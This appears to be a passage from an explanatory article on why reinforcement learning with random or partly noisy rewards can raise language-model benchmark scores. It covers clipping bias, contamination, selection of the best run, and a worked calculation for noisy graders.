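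The other explanations mostly describe different parts of the same process. The coin flips move the model randomly, and clipping may tilt that movement slightly towards common tokens. The model's skills and the prompts determine whether any nearby habits are better than the current one. Code reasoning is one such habit. Memorized answers, which Yan and colleagues traced to particular layers, may be another. Contamination could therefore explain some of the gains on MATH-500, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* found no steady gain from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic. But contamination can't explain all the gains, because OLMo 2 also improved on generated problems.

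Random movement can also raise the average score without any bias towards good answers, because a low score has more room to rise than to fall. Suppose a model can settle into one of two habits, one with 13% accuracy and one with 70%. If all runs start with the worse habit and half switch to the better one, average accuracy rises by 28.5 points. If they all start with the better habit and half switch to the worse one, it falls by the same amount. This could explain why some checkpoints lost accuracy and why a poorly chosen starting prompt makes random rewards look so effective. That is only a guess, because none of these experiments tracked the habits of every run.

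Choosing the best run is a separate source of gain. Mao and colleagues calculate that picking one of eight runs by its test score can add at most three bits of information about which answers are correct. Those three bits can matter a great deal, because they may distinguish a run at 77% from one at 13%.

### From coin flips to partly noisy graders

All of these experiments used rewards that carried no information. None of them mixed real grades with random ones to look for the same effects, so applying their results to a grader that is usually right is an inference.

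The inference is strongest for groups in which all the answers are equally good. Suppose a model gets a prompt right 95% of the time, and the grader fails a random 10% of correct answers and never passes wrong ones. In a group of eight, all the answers are correct 66% of the time. In 57% of those groups, the grader fails at least one answer, and the update is exactly a random-reward update. Slightly more than half of the groups that produce an update on this prompt would therefore train the model on noise alone. If the model were right only half the time, almost none would.

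Training with a noisy grader may become more like training on coin flips as the model masters its prompts. If clipping favours common tokens, the noise could strengthen whichever method the model already uses most. The accurate grades in the other groups still push the model towards correct answers, so the effect is likely to be much weaker than in the experiments that used only random rewards.

None of this applies to errors that depend on the answer, such as timeouts that mostly affect slow programs, because their average update is nonzero even without clipping.
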